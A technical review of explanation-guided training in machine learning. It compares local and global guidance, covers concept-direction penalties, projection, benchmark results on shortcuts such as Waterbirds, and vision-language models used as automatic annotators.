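Some shortcuts have no single feature or location. If the X-rays from one hospital are brighter than the rest, the shortcut affects every pixel, and a mask cannot separate it from the bones. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) corrects a model that uses such a shortcut through its internal activations. At a chosen layer, each image $x$ has a list of activations $a(x)$, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. A property such as brightness tends to move this point in a direction $h$, called a concept direction.

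People label a set of images by whether they have the property, with $t = 1$ if they do and $t = 0$ if they don't. They need not mark where it appears. The direction is then

$$h = \sum_{x,t}\big(a(x) - \bar a\big)(t - \bar t)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar t$ are averages over the set. Suppose two bright images have activations (3, 1) and (3, 3), and two normal ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (2, 2) and 0.5, and the sum is (2, 0). The direction runs along the first axis, from the average normal image to the average bright one.

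Researchers more often find concept directions by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups. But the direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which the property changes the activations. For example, suppose brightness raises the first of two activations by 1, and both contain the same random noise. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise and separates the groups perfectly, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). This is 45 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0).

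Dreyer and colleagues measured this error by adding the property to images and recording how the activations changed. In VGG-16, their directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change (1 would be a perfect match). Directions from linear classifiers and similar methods scored below 0.6, even though the two kinds often looked equally good in heat maps.

### Making the model ignore the direction

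The loss penalises the model if a small step along $h$ would change its output:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and $\nabla_a \tilde f$ measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. If this gradient is (0.5, 1) and $h$ is (1, 0), the output changes by 0.5 per unit along $h$ and the loss is 0.25. Training freezes the layers up to the chosen one, because $h$ would otherwise lose its meaning as the activations changed.

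This method fits the definition of global guidance less neatly than tree regularization does. The direction is the same for all inputs, and the aim is a model that ignores it everywhere, but the loss applies to one image at a time. Liu and Avci's method is similar in this respect, but it uses a list of identity terms instead of a direction.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks. For three tasks, they added a shortcut to training images of one class only: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible pattern in pictures of skin lesions, and a timestamp in ImageNet photographs. The fourth shortcut occurred naturally in celebrity portraits, where people wearing collars rarely had blonde hair. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on test images that all contained the shortcut.

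| Method | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty with masks | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Penalty on the concept direction | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The masks did not help with the X-rays, where the shortcut covered the whole image, but with collars, which have a clear location, they worked almost as well as the concept direction. Across three networks and four tasks, the concept penalty matched or beat every other method on images with the shortcut. It increased VGG-16's training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty.

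On images without the shortcut, VGG-16 lost at most 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, but another network lost 5.5 points on skin lesions. The researchers suggest that the unwanted direction partly overlapped with useful ones. To reduce such harm, they can limit the penalty to one class. A model can then stop using timestamps to recognise a fish but still use similar features to recognise a digital clock.

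### Removing the direction

Instead of training a model to ignore a direction, one can delete it from the activations:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

After this step, called a projection, the later layers receive no information along $h$. When researchers use projection during training, it fits the definition of global guidance better than the gradient penalty does, because the operation is the same for every input.

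Dreyer and colleagues compared their penalty with a similar method that needs no further training. At test time, the method sets the activation along $h$ to its average for images without the shortcut. On the hand X-rays, it worked almost as well as the penalty, raising VGG-16's accuracy from 49.8% to 77.4%. But in the hair colour task, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93.7% to 56.6%. In the worst case, a different network's accuracy on ordinary skin lesion images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. The later layers were not retrained on the altered activations, which may explain part of these drops.

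Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies projections to language models during fine-tuning. Researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. They then project these directions out throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without them. The method doesn't require changing the training data or annotating individual examples. But people have to interpret the directions correctly, and the model may still represent the same concept along other directions.

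## How much more common is local guidance, and why?

Most published work on explanation guidance is local, as Gao and colleagues note in their 2024 survey. They give no numbers, but they cite 45 local methods and 13 global ones. Two other surveys also cover more local explanations than global ones, though by smaller margins.

### Counting the methods

The count covers every work that the survey's taxonomy cites as a guidance method, but not works cited only for an explainer, a network or a dataset. Each method counts once, under the heading where it first appears, so the work by Erion and colleagues, which uses both local and global priors, counts as global.

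| Type of guidance | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 30 | 8 |
| Regularization | 6 | 5 |
| Data augmentation | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 13 |

The gap between local and global guidance is widest in supervision, where someone has to supply the desired explanation, and almost disappears in regularization, where no one does. This suggests that local guidance is common partly because of where the desired explanations come from, though the numbers are small and two methods counted elsewhere in the table also include local regularizers.

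Some of the labels are debatable. The survey counts Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier and the gene models of Weinberger and colleagues as global, but their losses apply to one sample at a time. Counting them as local gives 47 local and 11 global methods. The nine augmentation methods use explanations to create extra training samples, such as by masking irrelevant pixels, and many have no explanation loss. Excluding these as well leaves 38 local and 11 global methods. Local methods outnumber global ones by more than three to one in each of these counts.

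The survey's coverage is a bigger limitation. It was last revised in October 2023, and its taxonomy has no heading for concept directions. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) covers concept-based work separately. The first survey also doesn't cite a 2022 paper by Anders and colleagues on finding and removing shortcuts, which is included in Ecosyste.ms' reading list *Awesome Explanatory Supervision*. Adding more of this work would probably narrow the gap between local and global guidance, but it is hard to say by how much, since some concept methods, such as Dreyer and colleagues' penalty, combine a global direction with a loss on each image.

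### Two other surveys

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list 15 studies in which people used explanations to debug language models. Ten used only local explanations, two used only global ones and three used both.

They found most of these studies by following citations from a few central papers. They then ran 16 searches, each including the words "debugging" and "learning", a word for text and a word for explanation. None of the search terms specifically targeted work on concepts, attention supervision or regularization. The survey dates from 2021 and leaves out studies of data other than text. One study excluded for this reason, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020), uses global explanations. It summarises a classifier's behaviour in simple rules, which help a person find examples that the classifier gets wrong.

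Debugging is also broader than explanation guidance. The feedback influenced the training process itself in only four of the 15 studies. In the others, people changed the training data or adjusted the model's parameters directly.

Teso and colleagues list 14 methods that use local explanations and eight that use global ones. The split depends heavily on the method's purpose. Both methods for training a new model use local explanations, as do 12 of the 15 for debugging. All five methods for editing a model use global rules, so a survey that covered more work on editing would include more global methods.

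The surveys also classify some of the same work differently. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list a 2021 method by Yao and colleagues as local, while Teso and colleagues list it as global. EluciDebug, the email program with editable word weights, is local in one table and both local and global in the other. The finding that local guidance is more common is therefore more reliable than the exact ratio.

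### Has the pattern changed since?

Recent papers mostly still use local guidance. Dembinsky and colleagues compared four training objectives in November 2026, all of which use a separate mask for each image. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) both compare Grad-CAM maps of medical images with boxes around the diseased areas. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the KL divergence between a model's word scores and the human rationale for each text. It applies this loss only to texts whose correct label is harmful, because only those have something to highlight.

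Three more papers follow the same approach in other settings. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trains image classifiers with an explanation for each image. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) provides a target heat map for each image to a network that locates crack tips. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) applies local regularization to tabular data.

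These seven papers show no sign of a general move towards global guidance, but they are not a systematic sample, and there are exceptions. One is concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, which removes the same directions from a language model's activations for every input.

### The proposed causes

Some of the proposed causes make local guidance more convenient than global guidance, while others would give it an advantage even if both were equally easy to use. Researchers have suggested most of these causes in print, but they were usually explaining a trend they had noticed and had not tested the explanation.

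| Proposed cause | Kind of reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People can explain one example more easily than a whole model | Mostly convenience | Stated by Gao and colleagues |
| Local attribution methods were ready to use | Convenience | Stated by Gao and colleagues |
| Public datasets already had masks and rationales | Convenience | Partly stated by Gao and colleagues |
| Losses on single samples suit training in small batches | Convenience | Inferred from how training works |
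| Global explanations of complex models hide detail | Merit | Suggested by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni |
| A pixel position has no fixed meaning across images | Merit, for some data | Suggested by Weinberger and colleagues |

### Explaining one example is easier

Gao and colleagues give ease of annotation as one of two main reasons why local supervision is popular. Most people can outline a bird in a photograph, but nobody can write down how every pixel should affect the probability of "bird". Teso and colleagues likewise argue that explaining comes naturally to people, citing a 2007 study by Stumpf and colleagues in which users who could give feedback in any form gave plenty of it without difficulty. The study supports the claim that people can explain their judgements, but it does not show that they find global explanations harder.

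Researchers who have tried to specify global knowledge report that it is difficult. Weinberger and colleagues say an expert may know which facts about a gene are relevant but is much less likely to know exactly how those facts determine its importance. Erion and colleagues say people often have beliefs about how a model should treat its inputs but struggle to express them as a penalty on a network's parameters.

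However, some global knowledge is easy to state. Writing a list of identity terms or the phrase "a photo of a bird" takes far less work than making thousands of masks. Gao and colleagues say that one set of target attributions for the whole task is much more affordable than annotations for every sample. The hard part is often turning the knowledge into a target for a global explanation. The methods that used the identity terms and the bird phrase avoided this step by applying the knowledge to one sample at a time.

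### Ready-made explainers

The other reason Gao and colleagues give is the development of local explanation techniques such as Grad-CAM and attention. The dates of the methods in their taxonomy do not show that these techniques favoured local guidance, because local and global methods both grew along with deep learning research in general. Of the 45 local methods, 42 date from 2016 or later, after attention had become established and around the time Grad-CAM appeared, but so do 11 of the 13 global methods.

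The tools suit attributions better than surrogate models because training needs a differentiable explainer. Attributions are generally differentiable, but decision trees aren't, so Wu and colleagues needed a second network.

Ready-made attributions cannot explain why researchers so rarely train on averages, because averaging takes only one more line of code once a program has computed an attribution for each sample. Gao and colleagues write that this kind of global guidance can adopt local techniques with little or no extra effort. Yet of the two methods they list under this heading, only the one by Erion and colleagues has a loss that uses averages. Averages must be less useful or less attractive for some other reason.

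### Existing annotations

Researchers who want to try local guidance can often download the annotations. Gao and colleagues list 24 public datasets with human explanations: ten of images, seven of text, four of questions about images and three of molecules. The annotations in all 24 are for individual samples. None contains tabular data of the kind used in medicine or finance, and none includes a target for a global explanation.

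Some of these annotations were originally made for other work. To build a dataset for recognising glasses, Gao and colleagues reused masks that people had drawn to label the parts of faces. Their dataset for finding prohibited items in luggage X-rays already had boxes around the items. They also attribute the many studies of explanation guidance on medical images to the availability of expert annotations. This directly supports the idea that existing data steers research, although they don't use it to explain why the studies are local.

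Interest in local guidance also leads researchers to make more datasets for it. Members of the survey team host seven of the 24 datasets. Annotators drew the masks for two of these, on gender and outdoor scenes, specifically to explain the classifications.

Teso and colleagues say that most datasets, unlike these collections, have no relevance labels for individual pixels or words. Existing annotations therefore help explain why researchers keep using the same benchmarks, but they explain less well why someone with a new dataset would choose local guidance. For text, language models may make the lack of annotations less of an obstacle. *From Attribution to Action* cites work that trains small models on rationales written by larger ones.

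### Training in small batches

Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data, and a loss on single samples fits this well. The average loss over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole dataset, meaning that it is correct on average. This isn't true of a loss on average attributions. Suppose a feature has average attribution $\bar a$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and its target is $t$. If each batch contains $B$ independently drawn samples with average attribution $\bar a_B$, then

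$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar a_B - t)^2\big] = (\bar a - t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

The last term appears only because of the batches. With a batch of one, the result is the same as the loss on single samples. If a word's attribution is 0.5 in half the comments and −0.5 in the rest, and the target is zero, the loss on the average attribution is zero over the whole dataset, 0.005 on average with batches of 50, and 0.25 with batches of one. A loss meant to be global therefore also penalises differences between samples, more so with smaller batches.

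For common features and ordinary batch sizes, this extra term is minor. Surrogates have a more serious problem, since a decision tree fitted to 50 patients may differ a lot from one fitted to 5,000. But this problem can be overcome too. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Burkart and colleagues that regularizes a network batch by batch using a global list of rules. None of the three surveys gives batch training as a reason for the popularity of local guidance, and it is probably a minor one.

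### Detail that global explanations leave out

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that a global explanation can hardly show how a complex model works in a form that people understand, so people miss some of the faults and cannot correct them. Their example is FIND, a 2020 system by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues. It shows a word cloud for each feature that a text classifier has learned, and people switch off the features that look irrelevant. FIND worked better on large faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones, such as those in a classifier trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on another.

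This is only weak evidence for local explanations, because subtle faults are harder to find by any method and the example includes no comparison with people who saw local explanations of the same models.

If complexity were the main obstacle, global explanations should be more common for simple models. The 15 debugging studies allow a rough check. Five used naïve Bayes classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight, and three of them included global explanations, compared with two of the other ten studies. But Kulesza was the first author of all three, so the difference may reflect one group's preferences. Four other studies used logistic regression, which also gives each word a fixed weight, and all four used only local explanations. The full list of weights could have served as a global explanation, so complexity can't be the whole reason.

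Popordanoska and colleagues argue that local explanations may also make a classifier look better than it is. In their simulations, showing people global explanations instead produced models at least as good as those from other interactive methods.

### Features that keep their meaning

A column in a table has the same meaning in every row, but a pixel position has no fixed meaning across photographs. For example, suppose each photograph has two cells, and the bird is in the left cell half the time and in the right cell the other half. A model that uses only the bird has the attribution map (1, 0) for the first kind of photograph and (0, 1) for the second, which average to (0.5, 0.5). A model that uses only the background has the same two maps swapped, so its average is also (0.5, 0.5). No loss on the average can distinguish the two models, but a mask for each photograph can.

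This would explain why so few researchers train image models on averages, even though the tools for it exist. Weinberger and colleagues nearly make this point when they caution about shared targets for images. They add that these targets have worked for tables of biomedical data, where a feature's importance is likely to be similar across samples.

The known uses of global guidance mostly fit this explanation. Erion and colleagues are a good test because they worked with both kinds of data. For genes and health records, their penalties use each feature's average attribution over the dataset. For images, the penalty is

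$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} |\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}| + |\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}|$$

where $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of image $\ell$. It compares neighbouring pixels within each image and only then adds up the results, so it never averages a pixel position across images. Gao and colleagues describe this image work as using a global saliency map, but the formula contains no such map.

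Wu and colleagues' trees use patients' measurements, and the editable rules that Teso and colleagues give as examples refer to salary, age and employment. Text falls between tables and images because the fifth word of a comment has no fixed meaning, but a particular word means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. This makes a task-wide list of words possible, although such a list causes errors when the same word is neutral in one comment and an insult in another.

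The crack-tip study shows how an object's position can favour local guidance. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, its target explanations come from the stress field around the tip of the crack. The same physics applies to every image, so the knowledge is as general as a list of words. But the tip's position can vary, so each image needs its own target. The *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation* paper compares the target heat map with the model's using cosine similarity, which depends on their pattern, not their overall strength.

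The argument applies to pixel positions rather than to images in general. One shortcut that Dembinsky and colleagues tested is a coloured square that always appears in the upper left corner, so a single mask for the whole dataset could train the model to ignore that corner. A concept direction also has roughly the same meaning in every image, wherever the property appears. This lets methods such as Dreyer and colleagues' correct an image model's use of brightness without a mask. Surveys that leave out these methods therefore make global guidance for images look rarer than it is.

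Local guidance is also possible with tabular data. The *Mesomorphic Neural Networks* paper uses a network that generates separate regression weights for each row, with a penalty that makes these weights agree with how the data vary nearby. Gao and colleagues also describe a local method for detecting fraud in online shopping. Features with a stable meaning make global guidance possible, but people may still want local guidance if the same feature matters more in some cases than in others.

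People's preferences for explanations follow a similar split. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that people valued global explanations when they wanted to know how each variable affected an outcome. People working with text, images or videos seldom asked for them, since they could inspect the material themselves. In some studies, global explanations added to the workload without improving performance. Although these findings concern people who read explanations rather than models trained on them, they may influence which explanations researchers choose to work with.

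### Does popularity show that local guidance works better?

For photographs, local guidance has an advantage over averaging pixel attributions, because the average loses the information that matters. It does not have this advantage for concept directions or for features that keep their meaning from sample to sample. There, the case for local guidance depends more on convenience and on whether people need to correct the model differently for different samples.

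The number of papers is also not evidence that the methods improve predictions. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that existing losses on explanations often fail to produce higher test accuracy than ordinary training, and sometimes lower it. It gives two reasons: the explanation may not reliably reflect what the model uses, and the prediction loss and the explanation loss may push the parameters in conflicting directions. Both problems can affect global guidance too, but most of the methods that have had them are local.

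## What does local guidance gain, and how many annotations does it need?

Local guidance usually brings a model's attribution maps much closer to the regions that people marked, even when they marked only a small share of the training images. Its effect on accuracy is smaller and less reliable. Accuracy is most likely to rise when the model has few training images, or when the training data contain a shortcut that fails on the test data. The broadest evidence comes from two benchmarks published in 2023 and 2024. In both, most of the image models were older networks such as ResNet-50.

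### Training on 100 images per task

For their 2024 survey, Gao and colleagues compared six local methods, but no global ones, on four image tasks. The models had to tell men from women, natural scenes from urban ones, faces with glasses from faces without, and luggage X-rays with prohibited items from those without. Each training set had only 100 images, while the test sets had between 392 and 5,298. The researchers trained every model three times and used intersection over union (IoU) to measure how much its Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the human masks.

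GRADIA and RES both train Grad-CAM maps towards human masks, and both started from the same ResNet-50.

| Task | Accuracy: unguided | GRADIA | RES | Overlap: unguided | GRADIA | RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 68.0% | 69.5% | 69.0% | 0.147 | 0.243 | 0.240 |
| Scenes | 94.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 0.397 | 0.378 | 0.435 |
| Glasses | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.134 | 0.375 | 0.302 |
| Luggage | 96.1% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.235 |

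Overlap rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and on the glasses task it more than doubled. Accuracy never rose by more than 1.5 percentage points. On three of the tasks it had little room to rise, because the unguided network already reached about 95% or more with 100 labelled images.

On the hardest task, telling men from women, GRADIA raised accuracy by 1.5 points. That is 10 or 11 of the 700 test images, and the survey does not report how much the three runs varied, so chance could explain the gain. The rise in AUC, from 0.664 to 0.764 with GRADIA and to 0.744 with RES, is stronger evidence. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, so it can rise a lot while accuracy hardly changes if the model's cut-off between the two classes is in the wrong place.

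Other methods did worse on this task. An unguided VGG-16 got 63.7% right. It got 62.4% with the later version of Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, which applies to the final convolutional layer, and 62.8% with a penalty on contextual decomposition scores. Saliency-guided training, which hides the pixels with the smallest gradients and needs no human masks, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.0% to 64.5%.

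On the luggage X-rays, the two penalties produced the largest accuracy gains in the comparison. VGG-16 rose from 91.7% to 95.0% with the gradient penalty and to 95.9% with contextual decomposition. But with contextual decomposition, overlap with the annotated boxes fell from 0.147 to 0.061, so accuracy can rise without overlap rising. Part of this fall may be due to measurement, because the researchers trained the model on contextual decomposition explanations but used Grad-CAM to measure overlap.

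The small training sets may exaggerate how useful the masks are in practice. Gao and colleagues had 1,736 annotated images of men and women but trained both the guided and unguided networks on the same 100, to imitate a shortage of annotations. In most projects, labels take much less work to produce than masks, so the realistic choice is between thousands of labels alone and the same labels plus 100 masks. The benchmark did not include that comparison.

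The survey also tested five methods on text. One of them, by Carton and colleagues, learns to find the words people marked and flags them for the classifier without hiding the rest. Its accuracy can be compared with that of an unguided model with the same architecture.

| Dataset | Training examples | Unguided accuracy | Accuracy with rationales | Unguided overlap | Overlap with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
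| Film reviews | 1,600 | 75.6% | 83.4% | 0.085 | 0.585 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 24,029 | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.076 | 0.473 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 97,957 | 87.2% | 89.3% | 0.036 | 0.707 |

The gain was largest on the smallest dataset. This may be because rationales mainly make up for a lack of examples, but the three tasks also differ in many other ways.

### Boxes on 25 photographs

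Rao and colleagues studied larger and more varied sets of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, in which one photograph can contain several labelled objects, such as a bicycle and a person. They used bounding boxes because these take much less work to draw than close outlines. They compared four explanation losses on several attribution methods, at layers from the input to the last convolutional layer.

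A stronger explanation loss generally improved the maps but lowered accuracy, so no single model was best. Rao and colleagues trained each combination of network, layer and loss with three different weights on the explanation loss. They compared the saved versions on F1 score, IoU and the share of positive attribution inside the boxes, and kept each version unless another did at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

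To find out how many boxes were necessary, they repeated the training on VOC with boxes on 1%, 10% and 100% of the images. With 1%, which is 25 photographs, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. IoU improved less, by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5. With boxes on 10% of the images, the results were about as good as with boxes on all of them.

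Guidance from so few boxes requires a larger weight on the explanation loss. If only one image in 100 has a box, the loss applies only to that image and contributes about a hundredth as much to training as it would if every image had one. Rao and colleagues compensated for this in their Waterbirds experiment by multiplying the loss's weight by 100.

Rao and colleagues also tested inaccurate boxes by enlarging them by 10%, 25% and 50% during training, then evaluating the maps against the original boxes. With the loss based on the share of attribution, the maps hardly changed. With the L1 loss, which pushes the model to spread attribution over the whole box, the maps became steadily worse as the boxes grew. Close outlines of the objects, available for a subset of the photographs, showed that the share-based loss put more of the attribution within each box on the object and less on the background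 in the corners.

So a few rough boxes are enough to change where the attribution falls, but accuracy went down slightly in the VOC experiment.

### Why guidance can lower accuracy on ordinary test data

Rao and colleagues found some guided models that were more accurate than the unguided ones. In one type of network, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4. Overall, though, better attribution maps came with lower accuracy. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the similarity between the training and test photographs. If bicycles often appear with people in both, a person is useful evidence for a bicycle, and guidance discourages the model from using it.

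Suppose a blurred shape in a photograph is equally likely to be a bicycle or something else, and a person is four times as likely to appear beside a bicycle as beside anything else. When a person is present, a model that takes the person into account gives "bicycle" a probability of 80%, while a model that looks only at the shape gives it 50%. The first model will be right more often as long as the test photographs follow the same pattern.

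The same point holds more generally. Let $x_{\text{obj}}$ be the pixels of the object, $x_{\text{bg}}$ the background and $y$ the correct answer as a number. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of $y$ given the available information, and more information can only reduce that error:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{\text{obj}}, x_{\text{bg}}]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x_{\text{obj}}]\big)^2\Big]$$

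*From Attribution to Action* proves a version of this inequality that compares a whole object with part of one. The same proof works for comparing a whole photograph with an object in it.

Guidance can still help in two cases that the inequality doesn't cover. First, the inequality describes the best possible predictor, and a network trained on 100 images is far from that. Such a network may learn coincidences in the background that would disappear in a larger sample, so a mask can improve its accuracy even if the test images are of the same kind. This may be why GRADIA and RES helped most at telling men from women. Second, the inequality assumes that the background predicts the answer in the same way during training and testing. If people in the test photographs mostly stand next to something other than bicycles, a model that relied on bicycles will be confidently wrong.

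### Gains when the shortcut breaks

Waterbirds tests this second case because each type of bird always appears on the same type of background in the training images, but not in the test images. In their experiment with boxes on 1% of the training images, Rao and colleagues chose the final version of each model using validation images that contained the shortcut. Their selection therefore did not use counterexamples, which a real project might lack.

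The table shows accuracy before and after guidance with the share-based loss, for the two combinations missing from the training set and for all test images. Each accuracy after guidance is an average over four runs.

| Network | Where the loss applies | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Input | 37.2% → 40.4% | 43.4% → 56.1% | 68.7% → 71.2% |
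| B-cos | Last convolutional layer | 37.2% → 41.0% | 43.4% → 53.1% | 68.7% → 71.1% |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN | Input | 39.8% → 47.0% | 38.6% → 49.2% | 69.1% → 73.1% |
| $\mathcal{X}$-DNN | Last convolutional layer | 39.8% → 42.5% | 38.6% → 54.2% | 69.1% → 71.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Input | 39.6% → 42.4% | 53.7% → 47.9% | 70.8% → 71.2% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Last convolutional layer | 39.6% → 56.1% | 53.7% → 60.7% | 70.8% → 78.1% |

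Rao and colleagues' main result is that guidance improved the B-cos networks on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group. But these networks did even worse on landbirds on water, where guidance raised accuracy by only 3.2 points, to 40.4%. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the guided model still relied heavily on the background.

The standard ResNet-50 gained the most when the loss applied to its last convolutional layer. Its accuracy on landbirds on water rose by 16.5 points, although the results varied widely between runs. When the loss applied to the input pixels instead, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by 5.8 points. Pixel-level attributions are noisy in standard networks, which may make them a poor training signal.

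Guidance also failed in some cases where the task was to classify the background. For example, the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with the loss at the input fell from 78.1% to 75.1%. Boxes on 1% of the images can thus help a great deal or do harm, depending on where in the network the loss applies. The Waterbirds experiment did not test more boxes, so it is unclear how many it would take to stop the model from relying on the background.

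### Vision-language models as annotators

Researchers no longer need people to draw the masks, because vision-language models such as CLIP can produce heat maps from a short description, as in Petryk and colleagues' 2022 method. Newer methods use the model for more of the annotator's work.

In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) used a model called WeCLIP+ to make a heat map for every training image. A person types one word for the relevant object, in this case "digit", and a few words for the background. They then trained a small network in two stages. For the first 11 or 13 of 30 passes through the data, depending on the dataset, the network learned only to match its class activation maps to these heat maps. After that, it also learned to classify the digits.

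The table shows the test accuracy on Decoy MNIST and ColoredMNIST, the two datasets used to test the method. In Decoy MNIST, a grey square in the corner of the image reveals the digit. In ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are reversed in the test images.

| Method | Source of the guidance | ColoredMNIST | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 0.1% | 52.8% |
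| Input-gradient penalty | People | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| Contextual decomposition | People | 31.0% | 97.2% |
| Concept distillation | Example images that people collected | 50.9% | 98.9% |
| *Learning to Look* | WeCLIP+ | 64.9% | 96.2% |

On Decoy MNIST, the automatic maps worked almost as well as human guidance. On ColoredMNIST, they worked better than the alternatives, but the network still got about a third of the digits wrong. The colour shortcut in ColoredMNIST is hard to mask because the colour is on the digit itself, so Yang and colleagues reduced each heat map to a thin band along the digit's outline to make the network rely more on shape.

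The method saves people from drawing masks, but they still have to know what the shortcut is. For Decoy MNIST, the background words included "corner", "patch", "box" and "corner patch", which describe the grey square. Someone who had not noticed the square would not have thought of them. Decoy MNIST is also not a good test of how much labour the method saves, because the program that added the squares can mark their positions automatically. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets are simple and that the vision-language model may pass on its own biases. For instance, a model trained mostly on pictures of ducks on lakes might include some of the water in its map of a duck.

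### Automatic maps for driving and robots

*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive a car or move a robot arm by copying recorded demonstrations. These networks can also learn shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to brake whenever the dashboard brake light is lit, because braking and the light always occur together in the recordings.

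Earlier methods addressed this by recording where human drivers looked, which requires eye-tracking equipment. AutoFocus-IL replaces the eye tracker with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. The process has four steps:

1. The model looks at 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists objects that might appear.
2. A separate object detector finds these objects in every frame and tracks them.
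3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model sees the new frame and the expert's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action.
4. A program places a blurred spot on each selected object, with fainter and wider spots where the object was in the previous four frames.

Training then penalises strong activations in the network's last convolutional layer outside these spots. This is not quite a loss on an attribution, because the activations do not show how much each region contributed to the action.

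The researchers tested AutoFocus-IL in the CARLA driving simulator, using a score that combines success, safety and efficiency. On routes from the training data, plain imitation scored 47.8 and AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4. On new routes, they scored 12.2 and 30.2. AutoFocus-IL also scored about two points higher than the best method using human gaze on both sets of routes, but this difference could be chance, since each method had only 20 test drives and AutoFocus-IL's standard error was three to four points. The results do suggest that automatic maps can be about as useful as eye tracking.

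On a real robot arm, AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts at lifting a carrot or pulling a pot, compared with 8 of 40 for plain imitation. The difference was greatest when the researchers put irrelevant objects in the background. AutoFocus-IL then succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and plain imitation in 1 of 20.

Driving required many more guided images than Rao and colleagues' experiment on VOC. The driving score kept rising until about 75% of the frames had a map, whereas boxes on 10% of the photographs were enough for VOC. But the driving score measured how well the network drove, while the VOC result was about how well the maps matched the boxes. A model may need far fewer annotations to improve its maps than to improve its performance. Automatic annotation makes the larger number practical.

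The automatic annotator's errors also mattered. The object detector could not recognise the robot's gripper, so the researchers had to train another detector for it. The object detector could also briefly miss an object, and the fading spots from earlier frames help fill such gaps. Without them, the average driving score fell from 41.0 to 28.3.

Another error, outdated importance ratings, is harder to repair. The vision-language model rates an object's importance only when the set of visible objects changes. If a pedestrian on the pavement steps into the road while the same objects remain in view, the map may still leave the pedestrian out. The penalty would then train the network to ignore someone it should brake for.

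### Learning the mask along with the classifier

Some general-purpose tools, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), can outline objects without a description of the task. SAM's outlines can be sharp but cover the wrong thing. In one photograph from *From Attribution to Action*, SAM mainly marked the surroundings and left out the dogs that the classifier was supposed to recognise.

The paper tested classifiers trained on such masks, using VLCS, a collection of about 25,000 photographs from four sources. The table shows accuracy with several kinds of mask. ALIGN, the paper's own method, learns its masks during training.

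| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| ALIGN | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

The paper concludes in its discussion that fixed masks are better than none, but SAM's masks lowered accuracy on all four datasets. They also did worse than masks that marked bright pixels as important. On VOC2007, these brightness masks came within 0.01 points of ALIGN. Brightness has little to do with whether something is a car or a bird, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned anything about the object from the mask.

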